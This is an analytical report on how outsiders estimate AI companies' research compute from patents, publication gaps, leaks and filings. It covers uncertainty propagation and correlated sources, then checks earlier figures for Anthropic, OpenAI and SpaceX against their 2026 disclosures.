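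Patent counts from different countries are hard to compare because some patent offices are stricter than others. In the figures Griliches cites, France granted over 90% of applications until the mid-1970s and Germany only 35%. Classification also causes errors. One US scheme assigned all engine patents to both the car and aircraft industries, which made Japan appear to be a fast-growing inventor of aircraft when its companies were patenting car engines. Three decades after Griliches, Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, still described the uses and limitations of patent data as a core issue.

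### Why companies prefer secrecy

The best-known evidence on why companies leave inventions unpatented comes from *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh. In 1994 they surveyed 1,478 research laboratories belonging to US manufacturers. Managers estimated the percentage of their innovations for which each form of protection had been effective:

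| Type of innovation | Secrecy | Lead time (being first) | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 51% | 53% | 35% |
| New production processes | 51% | 38% | 23% |

The survey found that patents protected processes least well. Rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but they cannot see inside a factory, so the owner of a new process gains little by publishing a description of it in a patent. The survey predates modern AI and covered only manufacturers, but the same reasoning applies to AI companies, because rivals cannot see how a model was trained either.

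The managers also gave reasons for patenting that had little to do with making or selling the invention. More than half said they patented new products partly to avoid lawsuits, and nearly half said they did so partly to improve their reputation. A company that files for such reasons may hold many patents without having done much research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic patent

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examined all 69 patent families that OpenAI owned in July 2026. A patent family is a group of filings that protect the same invention. OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired the other 20 by buying Rain, a chip start-up, and Rockset, a database company. It had filed nothing before mid-2022, although it had been publishing influential research since 2015.

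The patents mostly cover products, such as a tool for editing documents and an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest, a patent analysis firm, found none on model architecture, pre-training recipes or methods for making a model behave. Its list includes a small group of filings on training, scaling and safety, so "very few" is safer than "none". Either way, OpenAI patents what rivals can see and copy and keeps most of its newer training methods secret, which fits the manufacturers' answers.

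Counts of OpenAI's patents differ. PatentVest found only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, because OpenAI had filed some of them in several forms. PARAT counts 28 AI patents, or 56% of OpenAI's total, which implies about 50 patents in all. PARAT identifies AI patents by keywords and patent-office categories, and this method left out nearly half of OpenAI's patents even though the company works almost entirely on AI.

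Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, according to PatentVest, but filed only about one itself, for an agent that uses a computer. It bought nearly all the rest, and the oldest carry IBM's name and predate Anthropic. Counting those as Anthropic's research would credit it with work IBM did in an earlier decade.

Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the first filing. In the United States, a company that does not file abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. In December 2026, most applications first filed after about June 2025 are therefore still hidden. This delay can make a patent useless as a warning. OpenAI filed four video patents on February 14, 2024, the day before it announced its video model, Sora. On the usual schedule, they became public in August 2025, 18 months after the announcement.

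Sometimes a company files a patent application early enough to reveal a project before its release. In April 2023, OpenAI filed one for a method of training a model to use a computer. On the usual schedule, the application would have been published by October 2024, a few months before OpenAI released Operator, its first agent of this kind. A reader could have learned from the application what OpenAI was working on, but not how many people or chips it had assigned to the project.

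### Patent rankings and computing power

If patents were a good proxy for AI research effort, companies with more computing power would tend to have more patents. The first four rows below are ordered by total compute at the end of 2025. The other three companies are among PARAT's leaders for both papers and patents.

| Company | AI papers over ten years (rank) | AI patents over ten years (rank) |
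|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 166 (70th) | 28 (202nd) |
| Alphabet | 11,213 (1st) | 4,387 (6th) |
| Anthropic | 9 (262nd) | 0 (398th) |
| Meta | 3,032 (10th) | 1,072 (27th) |
| IBM | 7,978 (3rd) | 9,135 (3rd) |
| Tencent | 4,915 (4th) | 10,493 (2nd) |
| Samsung | 3,534 (8th) | 7,228 (4th) |

Papers and patents rank the first four companies in the same order: Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic. That order has a rank correlation of zero with the order by compute. Four companies are too few for a precise result, but there is no sign of the close match that Griliches found among companies in general. Ranking by research compute would put OpenAI and Anthropic closer together, but would not put either of them nearly as far below Meta as they are in the table.

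One reason is that PARAT adds up ten years of filings, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. A young company with wealthy investors can rent a million chips within a few years, while a patent portfolio grows slowly. Another reason is that the counts for Alphabet and Meta cover the whole company, not only its AI division. Samsung can patent uses of AI in phones and household appliances without training a large model.

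Some companies also patent more readily than others. Alphabet has about 2.6 AI papers for every AI patent, and Tencent has about 0.5. If both did the same amount of research per paper, Tencent would file more than five times as many patents as Alphabet for the same amount of research.

Rankings also depend on which companies the database covers. CSET's *Examining Patent Data in PARAT* (2022) listed IBM, Microsoft, Google, Ping An and Baidu as the top five in PARAT. When CSET included every organisation that files patents, the top five became IBM, Baidu, Tencent, Samsung and the State Grid Corporation of China, a state-run electricity company. Ping An, a Chinese insurance and banking group, had almost no AI patents before 2017. CSET notes that "non-market factors" may motivate some inventors to file.

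PARAT has closed, and only the October 2025 version of its dataset is still available for download, according to ETO's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*.

### When silence is evidence

An analyst can also learn from papers that stop appearing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when research on nuclear fission vanished from Western journals. The strength of such evidence depends on a likelihood ratio:

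likelihood ratio = chance of silence if the company works on the topic in secret ÷ chance of silence if it does not

The odds of secret work after the silence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The illustrative cases below all start with a 20% chance of secret work, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Situation | Chance of silence with secret work | Chance of silence without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of secret work after the silence |
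|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company published often on the topic and still publishes on others | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| The company published often, but has since restricted all its papers | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| The company hardly ever published | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |

A company's silence is strong evidence only if it has a record of publishing and no other obvious reason to stop. Silence means almost nothing for a company such as Anthropic, for which PARAT found nine papers in total. A gap in DeepMind's papers is weaker evidence now than it was before the company tightened its publication rules.

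The record also has to be long enough to rule out chance. If a team publishes six papers a year at random times, there is about a 5% chance that it will publish none in a given six-month period. For a team that publishes two a year, the chance is about 37%, so a six-month gap means little.

Other public information can help rule out innocent explanations. OpenAI's robotics papers dwindled because the company closed the team, and an analyst could have checked this by seeing where the researchers went next. If the authors stay and the company advertises for more people in their field, it probably has not abandoned the work. If rival companies also stop publishing, the topic may have gone out of fashion, although Flyorov's case shows that several laboratories can start keeping their work secret at the same time.

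The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Suppose an analyst follows 50 topics, and ten of them have secret work under way. With the numbers in the first row of the table, eight of those ten go silent, and so do four of the other 40, so two-thirds of the silent topics have secret work. If only one topic has secret work, about five others still go silent for ordinary reasons, and the chance that a silent topic has secret work falls to about 14%.

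Silence also says nothing about scale. A team of six authors who stop publishing could be using 500 chips or 50,000.

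## Combining the signals and stating the uncertainty

To estimate a company's research compute in dollars, an analyst usually has to multiply several uncertain numbers. Each can be roughly right while the product is far off, so the analyst also has to estimate the product's uncertainty.

### A worked example

Take an invented laboratory that had about 500,000 H100e on average over one year. Its spending on research compute is

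total compute × 8,760 hours × research share × price per chip-hour

The analyst is 90% confident that total compute lies between 0.69 and 1.45 times the middle value, that the research share is between 35% and 75%, and that the price is between $1.50 and $2.50. Logarithms make these ranges easy to combine, because they turn multiplication into addition. The spread of an input is

spread = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 2

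| Input | 90% range | Middle value | Spread | Spread squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 345,000–725,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 0.371 | 0.138 |
| Research share | 35–75% | 51% | 0.381 | 0.145 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50–$2.50 | $1.94 | 0.255 | 0.065 |

The squares add up to 0.348, and the square root of that is 0.590. Since e^0.590 is 1.80, the true figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the estimate. The middle values give an estimate of $4.3 billion, so the 90% interval runs from $2.4 billion to $7.8 billion.

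Adding squares is correct only if the three errors are unrelated, so that an overestimate of one input often offsets an underestimate of another. Multiplying the three lowest values and then the three highest gives a much wider range, $1.6 billion to $11.9 billion. The true figure would be at either end only if all three inputs were at their lowest values or all three were at their highest.

Governments face the same problem when they estimate greenhouse gas emissions by multiplying an activity, such as fuel burned, by an assumed emission factor. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2006) recommends combining the percentage uncertainties by adding their squares, but warns that this works well only when the standard deviation is below about 30% of the mean. Above that, the rule understates the uncertainty and misses its lopsided shape. The standard deviation of the laboratory's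 estimate is about 37% of the mean, and the interval runs from 45% below the estimate to 80% above it. Working in logarithms avoids both problems.

The ranges also have to cover the same probability. Denain and Wu's price range, $1.50 to $3.00, is an 80% interval, with 10% of the probability on each side. The equivalent 90% interval is about $1.36 to $3.31.

### Which input to improve

If the analyst learned the research share exactly, the final factor would fall from 1.80 to 1.57. Learning the total compute exactly would lower it to 1.58, and learning the price would lower it only to 1.70. Learning the research share would therefore help most, but only slightly more than learning the total compute. The price isn't needed if the analyst wants research compute in chips instead of dollars, and the estimate is then 256,000 H100e, within a factor of 1.70.

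A second estimate of the same input also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the analyst has one estimate of total compute from power and an equally good, independent one from chip sales. Averaging the two narrows the factor for total compute from 1.45 to 1.30, and the final factor from 1.80 to 1.70. If one estimate is better, the analyst should weight each by 1 ÷ spread², so an estimate with twice the spread gets a quarter of the other's weight.

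Averaging is a mistake when the estimates contradict each other. If one method gives 300,000 H100e and another gives 1.2 million, each with a narrow range, their geometric mean is 600,000, which neither method supports. The analyst should look for the error and, until it is found, treat the two estimates as alternatives, each with its own probability.

Combining estimates into a single distribution can hide disagreement between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four published estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient: yearly rates of 1.17, 0.09, 0.99 and 0.92. The first gets half the weight and the others a sixth each. But the simulation draws from a single distribution with a 90% range of roughly 0.48 to 1.78, so it almost never produces a rate near 0.09. If it had drawn from the four separate estimates according to their weights,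 about one draw in six would have come from the lowest one.

### Simulation by random draws

Most estimators use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of its 90% intervals. For the invented laboratory, a simulation would give the same factor of about 1.8 as the arithmetic. Simulation becomes useful when the inputs do not fit the simple formula, for example when the calculation includes subtraction.

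An input may have a natural limit. The research share cannot exceed 100%, but with its assumed spread, about one draw in 500 does. The analyst can cut off such draws, as Epoch AI does by keeping the share of Meta's AI division between 10% and 90%.

If an input has two possible meanings, as OpenAI's power figure does, the computer can use each meaning in a fixed share of the draws.

Simulation also lets the analyst use signals that give only a minimum. Suppose the laboratory's published training runs must have cost at least $3 billion. The analyst can then discard the draws below that figure, about 15% of the total. The middle estimate rises from $4.3 billion to about $4.7 billion, and the interval becomes $3.2 billion to $8.1 billion. Most of the change is at the lower end, because a minimum gives little information about how high the figure could be.

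More draws make the percentiles steadier but do not improve the analyst's input ranges. Epoch AI says its own ranges involve "some guesswork".

### Errors that share a source

Errors in two inputs are often related because both come from the same source. Suppose the analyst calculated the laboratory's total compute by dividing its cloud bill by an assumed price. If that price is too low, the chip count is too high. Multiplying the chip count by the same price cancels the error, so research spending is the bill times the research share. If the bill is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, the added uncertainty in the research share makes the result uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. An analyst who treated price and chip count as unrelated would overstate the uncertainty, reporting a factor of 1.8.

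Treating shared errors as independent makes an interval too narrow more often than too wide. For example, five training runs might each cost about $10 million, give or take 40%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is $50 million, give or take $9 million. If they all come from one assumed price, they don't cancel, and the uncertainty grows to $20 million. This is why Denain and Wu used a common price for all models in each draw.

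When the estimates for two years share an error, part of it cancels out in the growth rate. Epoch AI allows an error of about 20% on each of the press figures for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. If the errors were independent, spending grew by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.5. But both figures came from the same outlet, which may have defined computing too broadly or too narrowly in both years. Epoch AI therefore assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, which narrows the growth factor to between 2.3 and 3.3.

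When an analyst can't tell how closely errors are related, the IPCC suggests calculating the result twice, once assuming the errors are independent and once assuming they are fully correlated. For the invented laboratory, these calculations give factors of 1.8 and 2.7.

### Many reports, one origin

Published estimates can also agree because they copy one another. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traced the number to information shared with investors. To make the company comparable with Anthropic, that number included sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI does not normally count. The figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. An analyst who assumed that serving customers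 costs 40% of revenue would estimate that cost at $28 billion a year from the first figure and $20 billion from the second.

The same can happen with research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. It applies that ratio to Anthropic, DeepMind, DeepSeek and OpenAI in every year from 2012 to 2024, which it calls a significant limitation.

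Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 probably comes from the same leak, although Epoch AI adjusted for amortisation and got a ratio of two-thirds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) built its own series of OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. All three works therefore probably rely on a single source for OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of related sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If N equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth

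N ÷ (1 + 0.5 × (N − 1))

independent estimates. Ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Exact copies are worth one.

An analyst does better to collect the evidence behind published estimates and build a new estimate from it than to average them. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that an average cannot separate what all forecasters know from what only one knows, and that it gives the private knowledge too little weight. If four analysts rely on the same leak and a fifth has both the leak and a power permit, the permit has little effect on a plain average.

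Estimates also lose their caveats as they are repeated. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 repeated either an estimate of 3 watt-hours per request or the related claim that a request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only five included a call for caution or a statement that the true figures were unknown.

### Tracing a figure

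An analyst can check for a common origin as follows:

1. Copy the exact wording, the unit, the period that the figure covers and the date of publication.
2. Follow each citation back until it reaches a document or a person that did not take the figure from someone else. If the trail ends at an unnamed source, record that.
3. Note what changed on the way, such as rounding, scaling up to a year, or a different definition. Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue was "nearing" $70 billion, and the Financial Times that it was "about" $70 billion.
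4. Count figures with the same origin as one source, and keep the version closest to that origin.
5. Check whether the remaining sources share an assumption, such as the same rental price.
6. Look for later corrections.

Epoch AI's database of AI companies follows much of this procedure. One entry lists OpenAI's staff in 2016 as 52, based on a tax filing, and notes that the New York Times reported the same number, "likely using the same source". Only 17 of the database's 74 revenue records list a second source.

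### How much weight each kind of figure deserves

How wide a figure's range should be depends partly on where the figure came from. The ranges below are Epoch AI's judgements, except the first, for which a few per cent is a reasonable allowance.

| Kind of figure | Common problem | Example of a range |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The definition may not fit the question | A few per cent |
| Company statement | Rounding and vague terms | OpenAI's power: 10% below to 20% above, before doubts about the definition |
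| Leak to the press | Old projections, missing context | Anthropic's cloud spending: about 20% either way |
| Rival's estimate | Bias | Anthropic's power: 29% below to 36% above |
| Analyst's model or guess | Little direct evidence | Share of Meta's compute used by its AI division: 33% to 80% |

This order applies only to figures for the same quantity. An audited total for all R&D is a weaker guide to research compute than a leaked figure for research compute itself. A prospectus can also mix audited yearly figures with unaudited ones for recent months.

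A figure from an interested party needs a correction for bias as well as a wider uncertainty range. OpenAI calculated a higher figure for its own revenue by applying Anthropic's method. Earlier in 2026, it had estimated that its own method would lower Anthropic's annualised revenue from $30 billion to $22 billion. Both calculations made OpenAI look better against its rival, though neither was necessarily wrong. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) traces the two methods to different views of who the seller is in a cloud sale.

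The IPCC advises correcting known bias before calculating the range, because widening a range does not correct its midpoint. When the direction of the bias is clear but its size is not, the analyst can widen the range on one side only. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more trust, as when OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $50 billion after they had heard $70 billion.

### Reporting the estimate

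A usable estimate states the quantity, its definition, the date, the interval and the sources. The date matters because the numbers change quickly. According to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $50 billion in September, so an undated figure could be wrong by a factor of almost 2.5.

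Definitions need the same care. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that both companies annualize revenue by multiplying four weeks of it by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12.

The analyst should also say whether the central figure is the median or the mean. For the invented laboratory, the median is $4.3 billion and the mean is $4.6 billion, because the high draws lie further from the middle than the low ones. Anyone adding up estimates for several companies should add the means, since the sum of the medians is too low.

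A full statement for the laboratory could read: "In 2025 the laboratory spent about $4.3 billion on research compute (median; 90% interval $2.4–7.8 billion). This covers experiments, data generation and training, including unreleased models, and excludes salaries and customer use. We estimated total compute from power permits, the research share from one press report, and the price of compute from rental surveys. The interval assumes that the errors in these three estimates are independent. If they are fully correlated, the interval is $1.6–11.9 billion."

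## Estimates checked against later company filings

In 2026 outsiders became able to check some of their estimates against company accounts. SpaceX published a prospectus before listing its shares in June. Anthropic published one in October and listed in November. OpenAI has not published one, but journalists obtained its audited accounts for 2025. The table compares figures that circulated before these disclosures with the disclosures themselves. Here, "leak" means a figure that a company prepared for itself or its investors and that reached the press.

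| Quantity | Outside figure | Later disclosure | Error | Basis of the outside figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 | $400–600 million | $386 million | Midpoint 30% too high | Press inference |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 2% too low | Leaked projection |
| Anthropic's revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% too high | Leaked result |
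| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% too low | Leaked projection |
| Anthropic's operating profit, second quarter of 2026 | $559 million | $974 million | 43% too low | Leaked projection |
| Anthropic's compute spending, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | About 2% too high | Leak |
| Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low | Leak |
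| Anthropic's other expenses, 2025 | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45% too low | Subtraction from leaked figures |
| Anthropic's cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue | 56% | About 15% | Nearly four times too high | PitchBook's model |
| Anthropic's compute commitments | About $180 billion | $518 billion | 65% too low | Public record |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $70 billion | $50 billion | 40% too high | Leak, with a different definition |

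Some of the disclosures are firmer than others. Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited, and its 2025 expenses and $518 billion of commitments come from a draft that Reuters reviewed in September. OpenAI gave investors the $50 billion figure.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

The largest revenue error is for 2024, when Anthropic was still small. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a press report that put that year's revenue between $400 million and $600 million. Parekh's *AI* gives the filed figures as $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. Revenue that grows more than ninefold in a year is hard to estimate from a few months of data, and the press report also appears to have been factually wrong. By 2025, reporters had Anthropic's own projections, and the error fell to 2%.

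Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 amount. That puts 2024 at about $2.4 billion, close to the reported $2.5 billion, although "three times" is rounded and the true error could be several percentage points larger.

Epoch AI's $6.8 billion figure for 2025 was 7% too low, possibly because it covers only training models and serving customers, while Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" line may include other costs. The projections were also made in December, before the year's accounts closed. Epoch AI had allowed for an error of about 20% in these press figures, so the reported total fell within its range. Growth from 2024 to 2025 was also within Epoch AI's range, a factor of 2.3 to 3.3.

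The filing also supports Epoch AI's guess that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024, not the $4 billion that smooth growth implied. According to Parekh, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue was $376 million, so it spent about $944 million on compute, or $3.8 billion a year. Spending rose by nearly half in the next quarter, so the annual rate at the start of January was probably between $3.1 billion and $3.8 billion. More than two-thirds of compute spending in 2025 came in the second half of the year.

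In November 2026, You extended the series for Epoch AI, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending grew an average of fourfold a year, but unevenly, rising about 5.6-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be 3.9 times that of 2025.

Two other leaks were probably accurate but easy to misuse. Where's Your Ed At, citing a source with knowledge of the billing, reported that Anthropic paid Amazon Web Services $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Those payments were about 55% of Anthropic's compute bill in 2024 and, if spending grew steadily through 2025, about 60% in the 2025 period. One supplier's bill gives only a minimum for total compute spending, so an analyst who assumed Amazon was Anthropic's only supplier would have missed roughly 40–45%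 of it.

The other leak was that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, when its operating loss was $2.98 billion. More than half of the cash went on a single payment for access to data centres, which a company normally records as an expense over the years it uses them. Cash spending can therefore surge long before the computing takes place.

### Expenses and profit

Outsiders did much worse on Anthropic's non-compute costs. Epoch AI put total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion by adding revenue of $4.5 billion to a projected loss of $5.2 billion. The filed total was $12.65 billion. Compute accounts for only $0.5 billion of the difference.

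The loss that Epoch AI used was EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which leaves out the yearly cost of equipment. Companies often publish versions that also leave out share-based pay. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own adjusted measure excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations. Different definitions therefore probably explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's adjusted loss was only about $0.25 billion smaller than its operating loss, so the excluded costs would have to have been about ten times as large in the second half to explain the whole gap.

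This error changes one measure of research intensity. If Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, that was 32% of its total expenses, not the 42% calculated from the earlier figures. Anthropic still ranks below MiniMax and Z.ai on this measure, but by a wider margin.

Profit is harder to estimate than revenue or costs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. In June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) compiled press figures, including a second-quarter projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports actual results of $11.555 billion and $974 million. The projection was 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for costs, but 43% too low for profit. Estimating research compute by subtracting customer use from a company's total compute has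 the same weakness when customers use most of its chips.

### Headcount

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. The nearest outside estimate is an indirect one from Epoch AI, which calculated in May that Anthropic earned about $14 million in annualised revenue per employee. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $30 billion at the end of March and $47 billion in May, which implies between 2,100 and 3,400 employees, depending on which revenue figure Epoch AI used.

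Press figures suggested that Anthropic's staff was growing about threefold a year. At that pace, 2,100 to 3,400 people in early May would have grown to 3,300 to 5,200 by the end of September. The filed number, 5,300, is just above this range, so the press counts were probably too low or hiring had sped up. For OpenAI, press counts were lower than those of market-research firms and seemed more reliable, but Anthropic's filing is a reason not to assume that is always true. The 5,300 covers all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers remains unknown.

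### Anthropic's compute commitments

Within about two months, published totals for Anthropic's future spending on compute ranged from $441 billion to $895 billion. In early September, The Information counted $517 billion of deals, according to Parekh. After Anthropic filed in October, *Fortune* published two different totals on consecutive days. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave one, and Tully gave the other, $441 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion based on the same filing. On November 2, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30.

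Part of this spread reflects new deals. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion a week later. The rest is probably because writers counted different things. A draft that circulated in October included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation, according to Parekh.

The September total is the easiest to break down because *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists it by partner. In June, Smalera had tried to compile the known commitments from announcements, press reports and SpaceX's prospectus.

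| Partner | Smalera's reconstruction, June | Anthropic's draft, September |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases of Google's chips | About $36 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Google's cloud | Not listed | At least $111.1 billion |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion | $110 billion |
| SpaceX | About $45 billion | Up to $84.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Not listed | $31.4 billion |
| AMD | Not listed | More than $20 billion |
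| Total | About $180 billion | $518 billion |

The reconstruction was close on Amazon but far too low overall. Some of the difference may not be Smalera's error, because Anthropic may have signed some of the missing deals after June. The draft's total also includes optional commitments, since Anthropic can cancel most of the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice. The leases and the Google, Amazon and Microsoft commitments are largely fixed and add up to $414 billion, or 80% of the total.

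An analyst who adds up the contracts that name a company will tend to miss the largest ones. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 documents naming Anthropic that other organisations filed with the SEC between January 1 and July 17, 2026. The smaller contracts were often the easiest to find. TeraWulf, a data centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 MW to Anthropic, while Google's and Amazon's much larger deals appeared only within those companies' totals. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic would lease, but its filing identified the beneficiary only as "a customer", although a press release about the same financing named Anthropic.

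Financing records have similar limits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, about what Anthropic said it would invest when it announced the programme in November 2025. That debt was less than a third of the value of the Broadcom-related leases in the September draft.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, published a reconstruction of SpaceX's prospectus in April 2026, seven weeks before the real one. The most important disclosure for estimating AI research effort was SpaceX's contract to rent computing power to Anthropic until May 2029. The reconstruction could hardly have included it, because SpaceX and Anthropic only agreed on the contract in May 2026.

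Even after the prospectus appeared, summaries of the contract differed. Smalera described it as exclusive access to the Colossus 1 data centre, while Cape Fear Advisors, citing the prospectus, described capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The difference affects any estimate based on the fee. If the $1.25 billion monthly fee covered only the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, each H100e-hour cost about $6.10. At the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google apparently agreed to pay SpaceX, the same fee would buy about 380,000 H100e, of which 100,000 would have to be at Colossus 2. An analyst who assumed the contract covered only Colossus 1 would credit those 100,000 to SpaceX's own AI division.

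Anyone who read SpaceX's prospectus in June could also have expected most of the jump in Anthropic's costs, without a leak, almost five months before Anthropic reported it. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 38% of Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute that quarter included the contract, it made up three-quarters of that amount.

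SpaceX's own results are harder to interpret as a sign of research effort. In October the company reported its first profit since listing, driven by its AI business, according to Parekh. But that business includes renting chips to other AI developers, which makes it look larger while leaving SpaceX's own researchers with fewer chips. At full rates, Anthropic and Google together would pay SpaceX about $6.5 billion a quarter.

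### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

Ed Zitron, who writes *Where's Your Ed At*, made figures from OpenAI's audited accounts public in June 2026, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

Revenue is a useful check on annualised figures, which companies and journalists publish far more often than full accounts. You and Bye (August 2026) wrote in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. A chart in the same Epoch AI newsletter shows the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI rising from $6.5 billion to $30 billion, which implies that OpenAI's rose from $5.5 billion to $21 billion.

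The year's revenue depends on the pattern of growth between those two points. Linear growth would give OpenAI $13.3 billion, and growth at a constant percentage rate would give $11.6 billion. The audited figure is between them. For Anthropic, the same calculations give $5.0 billion and $3.6 billion, and the filed figure of $4.6 billion is also between them. The annualised figures for 2025 were therefore consistent with the accounts, at least when each company used its own method throughout.

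The accounts provide only a loose check on OpenAI's compute spending. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* had predicted a cloud bill of more than $15 billion for 2025, and press reports later put the bill at $16.3 billion. The accounts show that close to half of OpenAI's costs, or about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. That is similar to the cloud bill estimates, but the payments to Microsoft may have covered more than computing, and OpenAI also rented chips from other companies.

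The audited total does help in estimating research intensity. If OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, as it had projected, that was 26% of its costs, compared with 32% for Anthropic. The total costs used for both companies now come from company accounts, but the research compute figures still come from the press.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

The figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue fell from a widely reported $70 billion to about $50 billion in autumn 2026, although its sales had not changed. The two numbers differed because only the higher one included sales through cloud partners. Checking other published figures could have revealed the error.

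You and Bye had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion at the end of August. Reaching $70 billion in September would have required growth of about 75% in a few weeks. In November, Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, which allowed a second check. At $70 billion a year, the four weeks on which OpenAI bases its annualised figure would have brought in $5.4 billion. That would have left $4.6 billion for the other nine weeks of the quarter, a rate of only $27 billion a year and far below the August figure. At $50 billion, the other nine weeks would have run at about $36 billion a year, which fits the August figure much better.

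OpenAI's usual method, which leaves out Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models, works better for estimating research compute. Microsoft paid for the chips behind those sales, so including them counts a cost that OpenAI did not pay and makes its research compute look too small. The broader method, which includes such sales, suits Anthropic because Anthropic pays for the chips when other companies sell its models.

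### How close outsiders came

Outsiders' estimates were within 10% for the largest lines in Anthropic's accounts, which were revenue from 2025 onwards and compute spending in 2024 and 2025. They were within a factor of two for Anthropic's other expenses, profit in one quarter and 2024 revenue, and for OpenAI's annualised revenue. They were off by more than a factor of two for Anthropic's commitments and the cost of serving its customers. The last error matters most for estimating research effort, because using PitchBook's margin gives a negative figure for research compute.

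All five estimates within 10% of the later filings were leaks. The two worst estimates relied on modelling or on public documents. Eleven figures from two companies are a small sample, and leaks are not always reliable, as the $70 billion figure showed. But reporters were mostly passing on numbers from the companies' own finance teams, so the close matches show that the leaks were genuine. They are little evidence of how well an outsider could estimate the same quantities from chips, power and hiring.

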